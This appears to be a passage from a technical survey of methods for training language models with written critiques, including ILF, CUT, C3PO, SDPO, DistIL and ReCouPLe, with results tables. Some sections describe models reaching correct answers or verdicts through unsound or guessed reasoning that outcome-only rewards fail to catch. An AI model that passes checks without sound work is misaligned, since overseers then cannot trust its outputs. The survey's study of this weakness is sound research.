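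CodeGen-Mono repaired only 2 per cent of failed programs at the first attempt when given the right critique, and 0.4 per cent when given a critique of some other program. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a second copy of the model to make repairs, using 44 critiques and the annotators' own corrected programs, and its success rate was 19 per cent. For 78 of 128 further tasks, this copy produced at least one refinement that passed all the tests, and the policy was trained on one such refinement per task. Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques in total, but the method needed 172, including the 50 for which no refinement passed.

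They then tested each model on 100 other tasks:

| Training data | Correct at first attempt | Correct within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Critiques and refinements by InstructGPT, better version | 25% | 59% |
| Annotators' corrected programs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF | 36% | 68% |

A model trained with ILF solves three more tasks in a hundred at the first attempt than one trained on the annotators' corrected programs, but this lead disappears within ten attempts. ILF's lead over training on the reference solutions is larger, but may have little to do with critiques. Chen and colleagues found that the reference solutions contained more code to which the model assigned low probability, which could make them harder to learn from. Scheurer and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3 could imitate refinements more closely than human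 summaries. Part of ILF's advantage may therefore come from training on text that resembles the model's own writing. However, ILF moved the summarisation model further from its starting point than training on human summaries did, which fits this explanation poorly.

InstructGPT's critiques were worse than people's. In samples of 50, human critiques addressed an average of 1.8 bugs and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1, and InstructGPT sometimes praised broken programs. But InstructGPT also wrote the refinements in its row of the table, so the difference in the trained models can't be attributed to the critiques alone. The results also don't include a comparison with reinforcement learning, although the tests used to select the refinements could have supplied a reward without any critiques.

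### Keeping the critique in training

A critique can also show which words to change. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, developed a method called contrastive unlikelihood training, or CUT, that uses it this way. It calculates the probability of every word in summary A twice, once after the pharmacist's real critique and once after false praise such as "The summary is accurate." A word counts as faulty if

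P(word | critique) > λ × P(word | praise)

where λ is a threshold that the developers set. Suppose "two" has a probability of 0.6 after the critique and 0.2 after the praise, while "ulcer" has 0.7 in both cases. With λ = 1.2, "two" counts as faulty and "ulcer" doesn't. Training then lowers the probability of the faulty words and raises that of the others. Locating the fault mattered, because training failed altogether when Xu and colleagues penalised every word of the criticised outputs.

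They trained two versions of LLaMA2-13b on 1,317 ready-made critiques that the paper treats as written by people. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. CUT raised the basic version's win rate from 2 to 61 per cent, while ILF raised it to 4 per cent. For the version already trained as a chat assistant, CUT raised the win rate from 81 to 91 per cent, while ILF lowered it to 79 per cent. ILF depends on good refinements, which here had to come from the 13-billion-parameter models. CUT's gains were smaller in larger models. The 7-billion-parameter chat model improved by 16 points and the 70-billion-parameter one by 0.3, but the larger model already won 93 per cent of comparisons and had little room to improve.

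CUT also beat direct preference optimisation on this test, though in that comparison it was trained on critiques from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues caution that the two methods are difficult to compare fairly because they need different data. CUT worked less well with a set of critiques that mostly praised the outputs.

A simpler way to keep the critique is to place it before the prompt and train the model to produce the criticised output. The model should learn which kinds of output go with which kinds of feedback, so that users can later ask for an output that deserves praise. The danger is that this also trains the model to write bad outputs. When Xu and colleagues tried this with the 1,317 critiques, the chat model's win rate fell from 81 to 37 per cent.

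*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) had more success with very short feedback. Its method, ALT, labels the model's outputs, trains the model on them with the label in front, then prompts it with the best label to get new outputs, and repeats. Labels from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" reduced the toxicity score to 0.08, compared with 0.15 for a similar method that used numbered categories and 0.22 for standard reinforcement learning. On summaries, labels from "Excellent" to "Horrible" matched reinforcement learning with about a sixth of the training prompts.

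Automatic scorers produced these labels, which are verdicts expressed in words. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the labels with free-form critiques that GPT-3.5 wrote of the summaries, the model they were training did no better than before training. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory critiques of the same summary, which may explain the failure. ALT therefore supports putting verdicts into words but provides no evidence that reasons help, and it didn't test critiques written by people.

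### Critiques applied too widely

A model trained on the pharmacist's advice to "check the number of tablets against the daily limit" might start adding daily limits to summaries of skin creams or recipes. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) call this overgeneralisation in *RLVF*. Their examples are short instructions about future behaviour, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A person would know that this doesn't apply to messages to friends, but the sentence gives a model only one case to learn from.

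Their remedy, C3PO, adds examples of where the feedback doesn't apply. GPT-4 writes some prompts to which the feedback applies and others that seem related but to which it doesn't. Unrelated prompts come from an existing collection. For each prompt to which the feedback applies, the model writes an ordinary answer and a version revised to follow the feedback, and is trained to prefer the revised one. For all other prompts, it is trained to keep giving its original answers.

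Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The first score below, on a scale from −1 to 1, measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same.

| Method | Improvement where feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
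|---|---|---|
| Feedback in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Self-distillation from revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Self-distillation, plus examples to leave unchanged | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference for revised answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO produced less improvement than putting the feedback in every prompt, but it avoided most of the unwanted changes. Comparing it with the "preference only" row shows how much the additional examples mattered. However, GPT-4 both decided where each piece of feedback applied and judged most of the answers. If it misunderstood what a person meant, the training would teach that misunderstanding, and the score might not reveal it.

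### What changed after these experiments

The early limit on model size no longer holds. Mistral-7B, which has about a twenty-fifth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3, could revise its own answers well enough to be trained on the revisions. But the later results with Qwen3-4B show that small models can still fail to use much of what a critique contains.

Newer work also supports using critiques and preference learning together. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked and explained why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite formed a preference pair with the version just before it, so the two texts differed mainly in the passage the annotator had criticised. Training on these pairs worked better than training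 on ordinary choices between two answers, or on pairs in which the model had rewritten the whole answer.

*Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) is a clear recent case of training a policy on people's critiques, but such experiments now appear to be rare. It trains models on critiques written by students, with the aim of producing better critiques rather than better programs. The models' critiques became more accurate even though some of the students' critiques were wrong.

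Other researchers have replaced the human critic with a model. *Text2Grad* (2025) uses GPT-4o's critiques on SLF5K, a summarisation dataset that is apparently the same one for which annotators wrote critiques in 2023. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus models stand in for human experts and critique short stories and research plans written by smaller models. Chen and colleagues predicted in 2023 that the gap between human and machine critiques would narrow. The switch to machine critics is consistent with that prediction, but it could also reflect their lower cost.

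## Training experiments with critiques written by machines

Reinforcement learning needs feedback on new outputs at every step because the policy keeps changing. One 2026 experiment used 19,800 training puzzles. A person who spent two minutes critiquing one attempt at each puzzle would need 660 hours for a single pass, and training would have to pause for the critiques. A model can write critiques as fast as training uses them, which is probably the main reason machines write most of the critiques in recent experiments.

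The practice goes back to 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model a short list of principles about harmful content. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replaced people's preference labels on harmfulness in RLHF. Writing a critique first made the rewritten answers less harmful when the model was small, but large models did about as well when asked to rewrite without one.

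### Critiques that exist only during training

Song and colleagues trained a small model with critiques from a much larger one. The learner was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and the critic was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. The learner attempted a problem, and the critic was given the problem and the attempt and wrote up to 200 words on what went wrong. The learner then tried again with its first attempt and the critique in view. A program scored both attempts, except in creative writing tasks, where a model scored them.

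Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts may improve only the learner's use of critiques. Song and colleagues therefore measure success on the first attempt alone and add one of two objectives to the training.

One objective is self-distillation from the second attempts. Unlike ILF, which trains only on the chosen refinements, it uses every second attempt, with a weight that can be positive or negative. If x is the problem, y the second attempt and R(y) its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), training moves the policy π in the direction

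(R(y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction that makes y more probable when the learner sees only the problem. The first factor determines how far the policy moves and whether it moves in that direction or the opposite one. It depends on the baseline b, the reward that counts as ordinary for this problem.

A poor baseline can stop the training altogether. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose the learner makes eight second attempts, and the critiques are so helpful that each one succeeds with probability 0.95. All eight then succeed 66 per cent of the time, because 0.95⁸ is 0.66. Their average reward is 1, so R(y) − b is 0 for all of them. The learner gets no update, even though it has just written eight correct answers that it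 may not be able to write unaided. With N attempts that each succeed with probability q, the chance of this is

q^N + (1 − q)^N

When q is above a half, better critiques make the update vanish more often. Song and colleagues avoid this by setting b to the average reward of the first attempts. If two of the eight first attempts are right, b is 0.25 and each correct second attempt gets a weight of 0.75. This weight falls to zero only when all the first attempts are right, and the learner then no longer needs the critiques.

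Another difficulty is that the learner writes its second attempts with a critique in view, so they are not a fair sample of what it would write without one. Multiplying each update by the probability of the output without the critique, π(y | x), divided by its probability with the critique corrects this exactly. For a whole output, this ratio is the product of the ratios for all its words. If each of 200 words is 5 per cent less probable without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004 and the answer has almost no effect on training, while a few unusual answers get enormous weights. Song and colleagues left the correction out, which biases the updates, but training was more stable and gave better final results than when they used limited versions of the correction.

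The other objective, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the critique. The learner maximises

J(π) − λ × E[ −log π(critique | problem, attempt) ]

where J is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the addition. For the painkiller leaflet, self-distillation would make the policy more likely to write "one tablet". Feedback modelling would make it more likely to respond to summary A with "The dose is too high. The limit is 600 mg a day." It therefore keeps the pharmacist's reason in the training, whereas self-distillation keeps only its effect on the answer.

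A model that can predict critiques can criticise its own drafts when no critic is available. Song and colleagues let their model do this for up to five rounds. Its answers improved more than those of a model trained on rewards alone, but the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

### Learning when success is rare

Before training, the learner solved about one in 1,000 Binary Matrix puzzles, which ask for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. A failed attempt gets a reward of 0 and, in the simplest algorithm, contributes nothing to the update. The learner would therefore need about 1,000 attempts to get one it can learn from.

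Song and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Consider a single direction in which training could move the model's parameters, and call each attempt's contribution in that direction its signal. Let p be the success rate. Among successful attempts, let m be the average signal and s its typical size (the root mean square). All other attempts contribute 0, so over all attempts the average is p × m and the typical size is √p × s. The ratio of the two is

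√p × (m / s) ≤ √p

because an average can't exceed the root mean square. The number of attempts needed to tell even whether the average is positive or negative grows as one over the square of this ratio. It is therefore at least of the order of 1/p. For the learner's initial success rate of 5.8 per cent on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, 1/p is only 17.

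Failed attempts also receive critiques, so feedback modelling can learn from nearly all of the 1,000 attempts. Song and colleagues also prove that rewards may be able to move the model in only a few directions, even when only successful attempts are considered. Predicting critiques can move it in the remaining directions if the critiques vary enough. The analysis covers only the start of training, because it assumes that all attempts come from the untrained model. In practice the model improves during training, so p rises and rewards become more frequent. The proof also does not show that moving the model in more directions leads to higher rewards.

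The extreme case is a learner that never succeeds. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) trained two models on 738 hard mathematics problems, including many that one of the models had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO left both models' results unchanged, and fine-tuning on the reference solutions made most test results worse. The models improved when they saw the reference solution during training and learned by self-distillation to do without it.

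### Large gains on puzzles and small ones on mathematics

Song and colleagues compared their two methods with single-attempt GRPO, which uses only rewards, and with GRPO on two attempts with a critique in between. The scores below are for first attempts, made without a critique. Writing is scored from 1 to 10, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Reward only | Two attempts with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
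|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing tasks) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

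On Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, both methods more than doubled the score of reward-only training, while ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts brought no benefit. On Binary Matrix, however, ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts reached 95 per cent without either method. The learner clearly benefited from critiques there, but hardly needed a special objective to do so.

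The gains in mathematics are much smaller. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the increase from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent is less than one problem. On MATH500 the gains over reward-only training are 2 and 4 points, and they rise to 4 and 8 points when training uses a different, generally harder set of problems. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help most when the test closely resembles the training, as it does for the puzzles.

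To test whether the wording of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a single sentence telling the learner whether its answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. Both versions allowed a second attempt, so the extra attempt can't explain the difference. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence for critiques than the results in the table.

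Some of the critiques contained the answer. In one Shortest Path puzzle, the learner claimed that no route existed. The critic listed every square on the correct route, and the learner followed it on its second attempt. Such help can matter a great deal, because after training on rewards alone, the learner answered "infeasible" for every grid. But such a critique is close to a demonstration, and it came from a model about 30 times the learner's size. The main comparison doesn't include a learner trained directly on the critic's own solutions, so it can't separate the value of explaining an error from the value of supplying the answer.

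A second attempt can also reach the right answer without sound reasoning. In one Knights and Knaves puzzle, the critic pointed out that the learner had assumed what it needed to prove, and recommended a truth table. In its 14-step second attempt, the learner mentioned a truth table and a test for contradictions, carried out neither, and then gave the correct answer. Self-distillation makes the whole attempt more probable, including the steps that establish nothing. A critique of the first attempt doesn't prevent this, because the reward for the second is still outcome supervision.

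### Scoring the first attempt again

Writing a second attempt takes time, and it can differ from the first in ways that have nothing to do with the critique. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without it. In their algorithm, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the model has two roles. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is the same model with the feedback also in view, and it only recalculates the probability of each word the student wrote. Each word then gets the weight

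log [ P(word | problem, feedback) / P(word | problem) ]

Suppose the word "two" in summary A has a probability of 0.6 without the pharmacist's critique and 0.2 with it. Its weight is log(0.2/0.6), or −1.1, so training makes the word less probable. If "ulcer" has a probability of 0.7 in both cases, its weight is 0 and training doesn't change its probability. GRPO would give both words the same weight.

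CUT also locates faults by comparing two probabilities, but with CUT a faulty word becomes more probable after the critique. This is because CUT prompts the model for an output that the critique describes, while SDPO prompts it for a correct one.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with feedback such as "division by zero", the line number and the input that caused the error. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 per cent accuracy with SDPO and 41.2 per cent with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. When applied to individual problems that the model almost never solved, SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Methods that use only rewards cannot start learning on such problems until the first success.

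For tasks that return no messages, SDPO used a correct attempt as feedback on a failed one at the same problem. On science questions and software tools, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6, although GRPO scored higher in biology with both models tested.

These results support using detailed feedback, but they don't specifically support using critiques. An error message shows what happened when the program ran, and a correct attempt shows what would have worked, but neither explains why the failed attempt was wrong. As Song and colleagues point out, a model can also get error messages after training by running its code, so it has less need to learn to work without them.

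Text2Grad instead converts each critique into rewards for the passages it concerns. The pharmacist's critique might become a reward of −1 for "two tablets" and 0 for the ulcer warning. These rewards locate the fault and fit into ordinary reinforcement learning, but they leave out the 600 mg limit that the critique stated. Song and colleagues object that the method reduces text to the same kind of numerical signal that reinforcement learning already uses.

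### How a better teacher can make a student worse

Self-distillation assumes that a student improves by moving towards a better teacher. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can fail. SDPO's basic formula measures the distance between the two with the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability) over the student's own outputs. Their counterexample has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The numbers below illustrate the same effect:

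| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.400 |
| Teacher | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.605 |
| Student after a reverse-divergence step | 14.5% | 48.2% | 37.3% | 0.386 |
| Student a tenth of the way to the teacher | 15% | 54.1% | 30.9% | 0.421 |

An idealised step with this divergence multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, raised to a small power (here 0.1), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The teacher is 60 times less likely than the student to give the mediocre answer, so that answer loses a lot of probability. More than half of that goes to the bad answer, which the student already gave three times as often as the excellent one, so the student gets worse even though the teacher is much better.

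If the teacher stayed the same, further steps would eventually bring this student up to the teacher's level. But the teacher in SDPO is the student when shown the feedback, so it changes as the student changes. Hübotter and colleagues slow the teacher's changes and use a symmetric version of the divergence, which makes training more stable. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the symmetric version doesn't guarantee improvement either.

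SDPO can also settle permanently on a worse policy. It corrects each word given the words before it, but doesn't account for how an early word leads to later disagreement between student and teacher. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step task in which disagreement arises only after one of the possible first choices. An update like SDPO's never changes the first choice, and the student ends with an average reward of 1/3. An update that also accounts for the effect of earlier choices on later disagreement reaches 2/5.

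Their remedy, DistIL, makes that second correction and replaces the divergence with cross-entropy, the average of −log(student's probability) over the teacher's outputs. A small step then moves each of the student's probabilities part of the way to the teacher's, as in the last row of the table. If the teacher is better, the average reward must rise. The proof assumes that the student can represent the move and that the situations it meets stay the same during the step. DistIL needs only samples of what the teacher would write, so a person could in principle be the teacher.

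In practice, DistIL did modestly better than SDPO. On science questions it averaged 76.1 per cent to SDPO's 73.0 with Qwen3-8B, and 71.9 to 68.8 with Olmo3-7B. On LiveCodeBench it scored 48.2 per cent to SDPO's 46.7. SDPO was less stable in longer runs, and in biology the best of its 16 answers became markedly worse after about 100 steps. The feedback again consisted of correct attempts, program output and reference solutions, so these tests compare ways of learning from extra information and do not measure the value of critiques.

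### How much comes from trying again

A model that corrects its answer after a critique has also had another attempt, which by itself makes a correct answer more likely. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured how much of the gain comes from the extra attempt. Without training any models, they had each of thirteen openly available ones, ranging from 1 to 120 billion parameters, try to solve problems and criticise the attempts of all thirteen, including its own.

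A solver had up to ten attempts at each problem and stopped when a program found its answer correct. After a wrong answer, it received an instruction to revise its solution, a critique it had written itself, or a critique from another model. The last column below uses the critic that worked best for each solver. The figures are the average percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

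| Task set | Told only to revise | Own critique | Best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 60.5 (+36.9) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 68.7 (+35.1) |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retrying without a critique produced between 43 and 56 per cent of the gain that solvers made with the best critic. A study that reported only the last column would therefore make critiques look about twice as effective as they were. Solvers were told to revise only after a wrong answer, so the instruction itself implied that the answer was wrong. The best critic added between 10 and 17 points to the gain from retrying alone, which is roughly the value of a critique over a bare "incorrect".

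Even that is probably too high. Cupiał and colleagues chose the best critic after seeing the results. With 300 to 512 problems in each set, luck alone could put the best of thirteen equally good critics up to about 4 points ahead of the average. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, the critics also saw test results or a report of errors in the grid, information that solvers told only to revise did not see.

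Models' critiques of their own work added an average of only 1.5 to 6 points to the gain from retrying. The two smallest additions, 1.5 points on Linguini and 4 on Omni-MATH, were on tasks where critics had no extra information. Results also varied widely between models. On Omni-MATH, GPT-OSS-120B gained 14 points by retrying alone and 7 with its own critiques, while Qwen3.5-9B gained 25 by retrying alone and 53 with its own critiques.

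The final scores on ARC-AGI-1 are less reliable than the gains. Gemma4-31B solved 10.5 per cent of these puzzles at the first attempt in the runs without critiques and 53.3 per cent in the runs that used its own critiques. It had not yet received any critique at that point, so something other than the feedback must have differed between the runs.

Differences between solvers explained 80 to 96 per cent of the variation in gains, and differences between critics explained 1 to 13 per cent. This fits the earlier evidence that models often fail to use what a critique contains. For an individual solver, the best and worst critics still differed by 9 to 16 points on average. In 30 to 41 per cent of comparisons between two critics, the one that solved fewer problems itself helped the solver more.

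The critics were told not to reveal the answer. A separate model checked their messages to one solver on Omni-MATH and Linguini and found leaks in no more than 5 per cent. It did not check Codeforces, where the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, solved 2 per cent of the problems by retrying and 21 per cent with critiques from GPT-OSS-120B. Such a weak solver may have needed critiques that almost gave it the program.

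Cupiał and colleagues tested models in use, so their figures don't measure how much of a gain would remain after training. But the same kind of control can be used in training experiments. Song and colleagues' correct-or-incorrect sentence serves this purpose, since it gives the learner a second attempt without a critique.

### When no program can check the answer

A program that checks answers also protects a learner from bad critiques. If a critique misleads the learner, the second attempt will usually fail the check, and self-distillation will give that attempt a weight of zero or less. Feedback modelling lacks this protection because it trains the learner to repeat the critique whether or not it's right.

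Only the writing tests lacked a correct answer, and a model scored them. On LitBench, self-distillation scored 8.80 and training on rewards alone scored 6.83. Feedback Descent, which improves text through repeated comparisons without changing the model's parameters, scored 8.25 on LitBench but only 5.30 on WritingBench, below the untrained model's 5.71. These scores measure how well a text suits the judging model, and readers might rank the same stories differently.

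The critics in these training experiments were models or programs, so the learners received no human judgement about what is wrong with an output. This matters little for the dose in the painkiller leaflet, because a model can compare the dose with the text and a program could catch many of the model's mistakes. But a machine critic can only predict whether a worried patient will understand the ulcer warning. If the critic and the scoring model both favour long, confident summaries, training will produce more of them and the scores will rise.

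Song and colleagues acknowledge that real-world feedback can be noisy or subjective, and expect that developers will have to filter it. A program can't filter complaints such as "too frightening", so someone has to decide whose objections count.

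## Experiments that add reasons to preference labels

Suppose someone is training a robot arm to pick up boxes large enough to store toys. A person watches two attempts at a time and chooses the better one. In every pair, the arm lifts a large red box in one attempt and a small blue box in the other, and the person always chooses the large red box. A reward model can reproduce these choices by scoring either size or redness. If the person adds a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", only size fits both the choices and the reason.

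*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from this example. In its method, ReCouPLe, the rationale limits which features the reward model can use to explain a label.

### Dividing the reward in two

ReCouPLe represents attempts, tasks and reasons as vectors, or lists of numbers. A ready-made language encoder, which stays fixed during training, turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A second encoder, which is trained, turns each attempt into a vector φ. The reward is φ · θ, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results.

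For example, suppose φ is a vector of two numbers, the first depending on the size of the box and the second on its redness. Let θ be (1, 1), so that the reward is the sum of the two numbers, and let ψ be (1, 0). After training on labels alone, φ might be (1, 3) for the large red box and (0, 0) for the small blue one. The rewards are then 4 and 0, which give the person's choice a probability of 0.98, so more training on the labels would correct very little.

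ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

aligned part = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) × ψ

remainder = φ − aligned part

For the large red box, φ · ψ and ψ · ψ are both 1, so the aligned part is (1, 0) and the remainder is (0, 3). The stated reason accounts for only 1 of the 4 points of reward.

Training then reduces a sum of penalties. One is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, calculated from the aligned rewards alone. These are 1 and 0, which give the person's choice a probability of only 0.73, so training pushes them further apart. ReCouPLe also penalises the difference between the remaining rewards, which are 3 and 0. The strict version squares this difference, for a penalty of 9. A looser version only requires the aligned rewards to differ by more than the remaining ones, and adds the usual penalty on the total reward. A final penalty applies when the aligned part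 makes up too much of the reward, which keeps the encoder from moving everything into that part.

Strict training might produce the vectors in the last column:

| Box lifted | Labels only: φ and reward | Labels and reason: φ and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large red | (1, 3), 4 | (3, 1), 4 |
| Small blue | (0, 0), 0 | (0, 1), 1 |
| Large blue | (1, 0), 1 | (3, 1), 4 |
| Small red | (0, 3), 3 | (0, 1), 1 |

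Both reward models rank the training pair correctly. When the colours are swapped, the labels-only model ranks the small red box higher by 3 to 1, while the other model still ranks the large box higher.

The example assumes that the first number in φ depends on size, but the reason alone can't ensure this. The language encoder processes only text, so the encoder for attempts has to learn what "large" looks like from the labels. If the larger box were always red, the first number could depend on redness instead, and the penalties would be equally low. The experiments avoid this by training on several tasks that share a reason but not a colour. The larger cube is red when the robot picks one up and blue when it places one in a bin, so only size explains the labels in both tasks.

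### Swapped colours and new tasks

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe in simulations where a robot had to pick up, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. The reward models received either numbers for each cube's size, colour and position, or camera images. The first four columns below show how often the reward models ranked a pair correctly after the colours were swapped, averaged over the tasks. The last column is for a task absent from training, in a different set of simulations.

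| Training | Numbers, 2 tasks | Numbers, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Labels and a separate reason score | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% | 62.7% |

The labels-only model did worse than chance on images from two tasks because it relied on the colours. The strict version of ReCouPLe doubled that model's accuracy on the images but gained only about 1.5 points on numbers from four tasks, and the looser version did worse than labels alone.

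The training tasks were pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and carrying it past a wall. The new task was to lift a puck and carry it to a goal. This result comes from only 100 test pairs, but policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards also did better at the new task.

The row with a separate reason score adapts earlier work by Peng and colleagues (2024), who had people pick out the features relevant to a task and compare two items on each one. That method requires a list of features prepared in advance. In the adaptation, the reward model also learns a score for the stated reason, but its main reward can still depend on colour. With numbers as input, this did no better than labels alone. When Hwang and colleagues removed ReCouPLe's penalty on the remaining rewards, accuracy on two tasks fell from 87 to 73 per cent. A reason seems to help most when training also discourages other explanations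 of the same label.

Adding reasons greatly reduced the number of pairs needed. In the picking task, 200 pairs with reasons gave 73 per cent accuracy after the colour swap, compared with 69 per cent for 2,000 pairs without reasons. A reason could therefore take several times as long to give as a label and still be worthwhile. Adding reasons to a quarter of 1,000 pairs gave 78 per cent accuracy, and adding them to all 1,000 gave 82 per cent. Using sixteen wordings of the reason, including "smaller cube is not picked", worked slightly better than using one.

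These savings are measured against adding more pairs with the same flaw. A few labelled pairs with the colours swapped might have corrected the reward model with less effort, but the experiments don't include this comparison. The reasons were also ideal, because a program generated both the labels and the reasons from the true reward. People may give reasons that don't explain their choices.

### Features, passages and tags

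Researchers had been asking people to identify features or passages for years before ReCouPLe. Basu and colleagues added questions about features to comparisons of robot behaviour in 2018. For text, Wu and colleagues (2023) used labels that named the type of error in spans shorter than a sentence, similar to the pharmacist's marked passage.

A fixed list of tags is a simpler way to collect reasons. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons between simulated drives across rough terrain. For each comparison, a person chose the better drive and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

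Their reward model is a small neural network that predicts both a score and the tags. The two predictions share a layer, so learning the tags can improve the score. Unlike ReCouPLe, this method doesn't require the score to depend on the feature the person named.

The researchers also tried regularisation, which here means penalising large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one moment to the next. This method does not use reasons. They then trained driving policies on each reward model, giving the learned reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 alongside an ordinary task reward. Three people compared the drives without knowing which policy had produced each one.

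| Reward model trained on | Reached goal, weight 0.1 | Reached goal, weight 0.2 | Raters' preference, weight 0.1 | Raters' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Labels and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Labels with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Labels and reasons with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

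Adding reasons clearly improved on labels alone, but regularisation without reasons did even better in all four columns. Adding reasons to regularisation raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other, though it kept the robot slightly further from obstacles at both.

A likely explanation is that a reward model trained on about 315 comparisons overfits, and anything that constrains it helps. Predicting tags constrains the model, so it may help regardless of what the tags mean. If Nayak and colleagues had compared reasons only with bare labels, the result would have looked like strong evidence for reasons. But with 30 test drives per method over four layouts, the study is too small to show that regularisation can generally replace reasons.

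### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

A generative reward model writes a critique of two outputs before it gives its verdict, so developers can compare its reasons with a person's. Training usually rewards only the verdict. This kind of outcome supervision is a much weaker check on reasoning here than in mathematics, because a model that guesses between two outputs is right half the time, while a guessed answer to a mathematics problem is nearly always wrong.

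*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A person rejected one because it contained historical errors. The reward model also chose the other answer, but it wrote that both were factually correct and that its choice had a better structure.

To measure how common this is, the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the main points of a person's critique of the same outputs. They report that 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The figure was 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a reward model. In mathematics, correct answers with invalid reasoning were rare.

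Judging by these numbers, Gemini seems to have guessed often. Its verdicts on this dataset were right 82 per cent of the time, and its wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. About 21 per cent of all its judgements therefore combined a right verdict with a flawed critique, and about 18 per cent had a wrong verdict. When its critique was flawed, its verdict was right only about 54 per cent of the time, close to chance.

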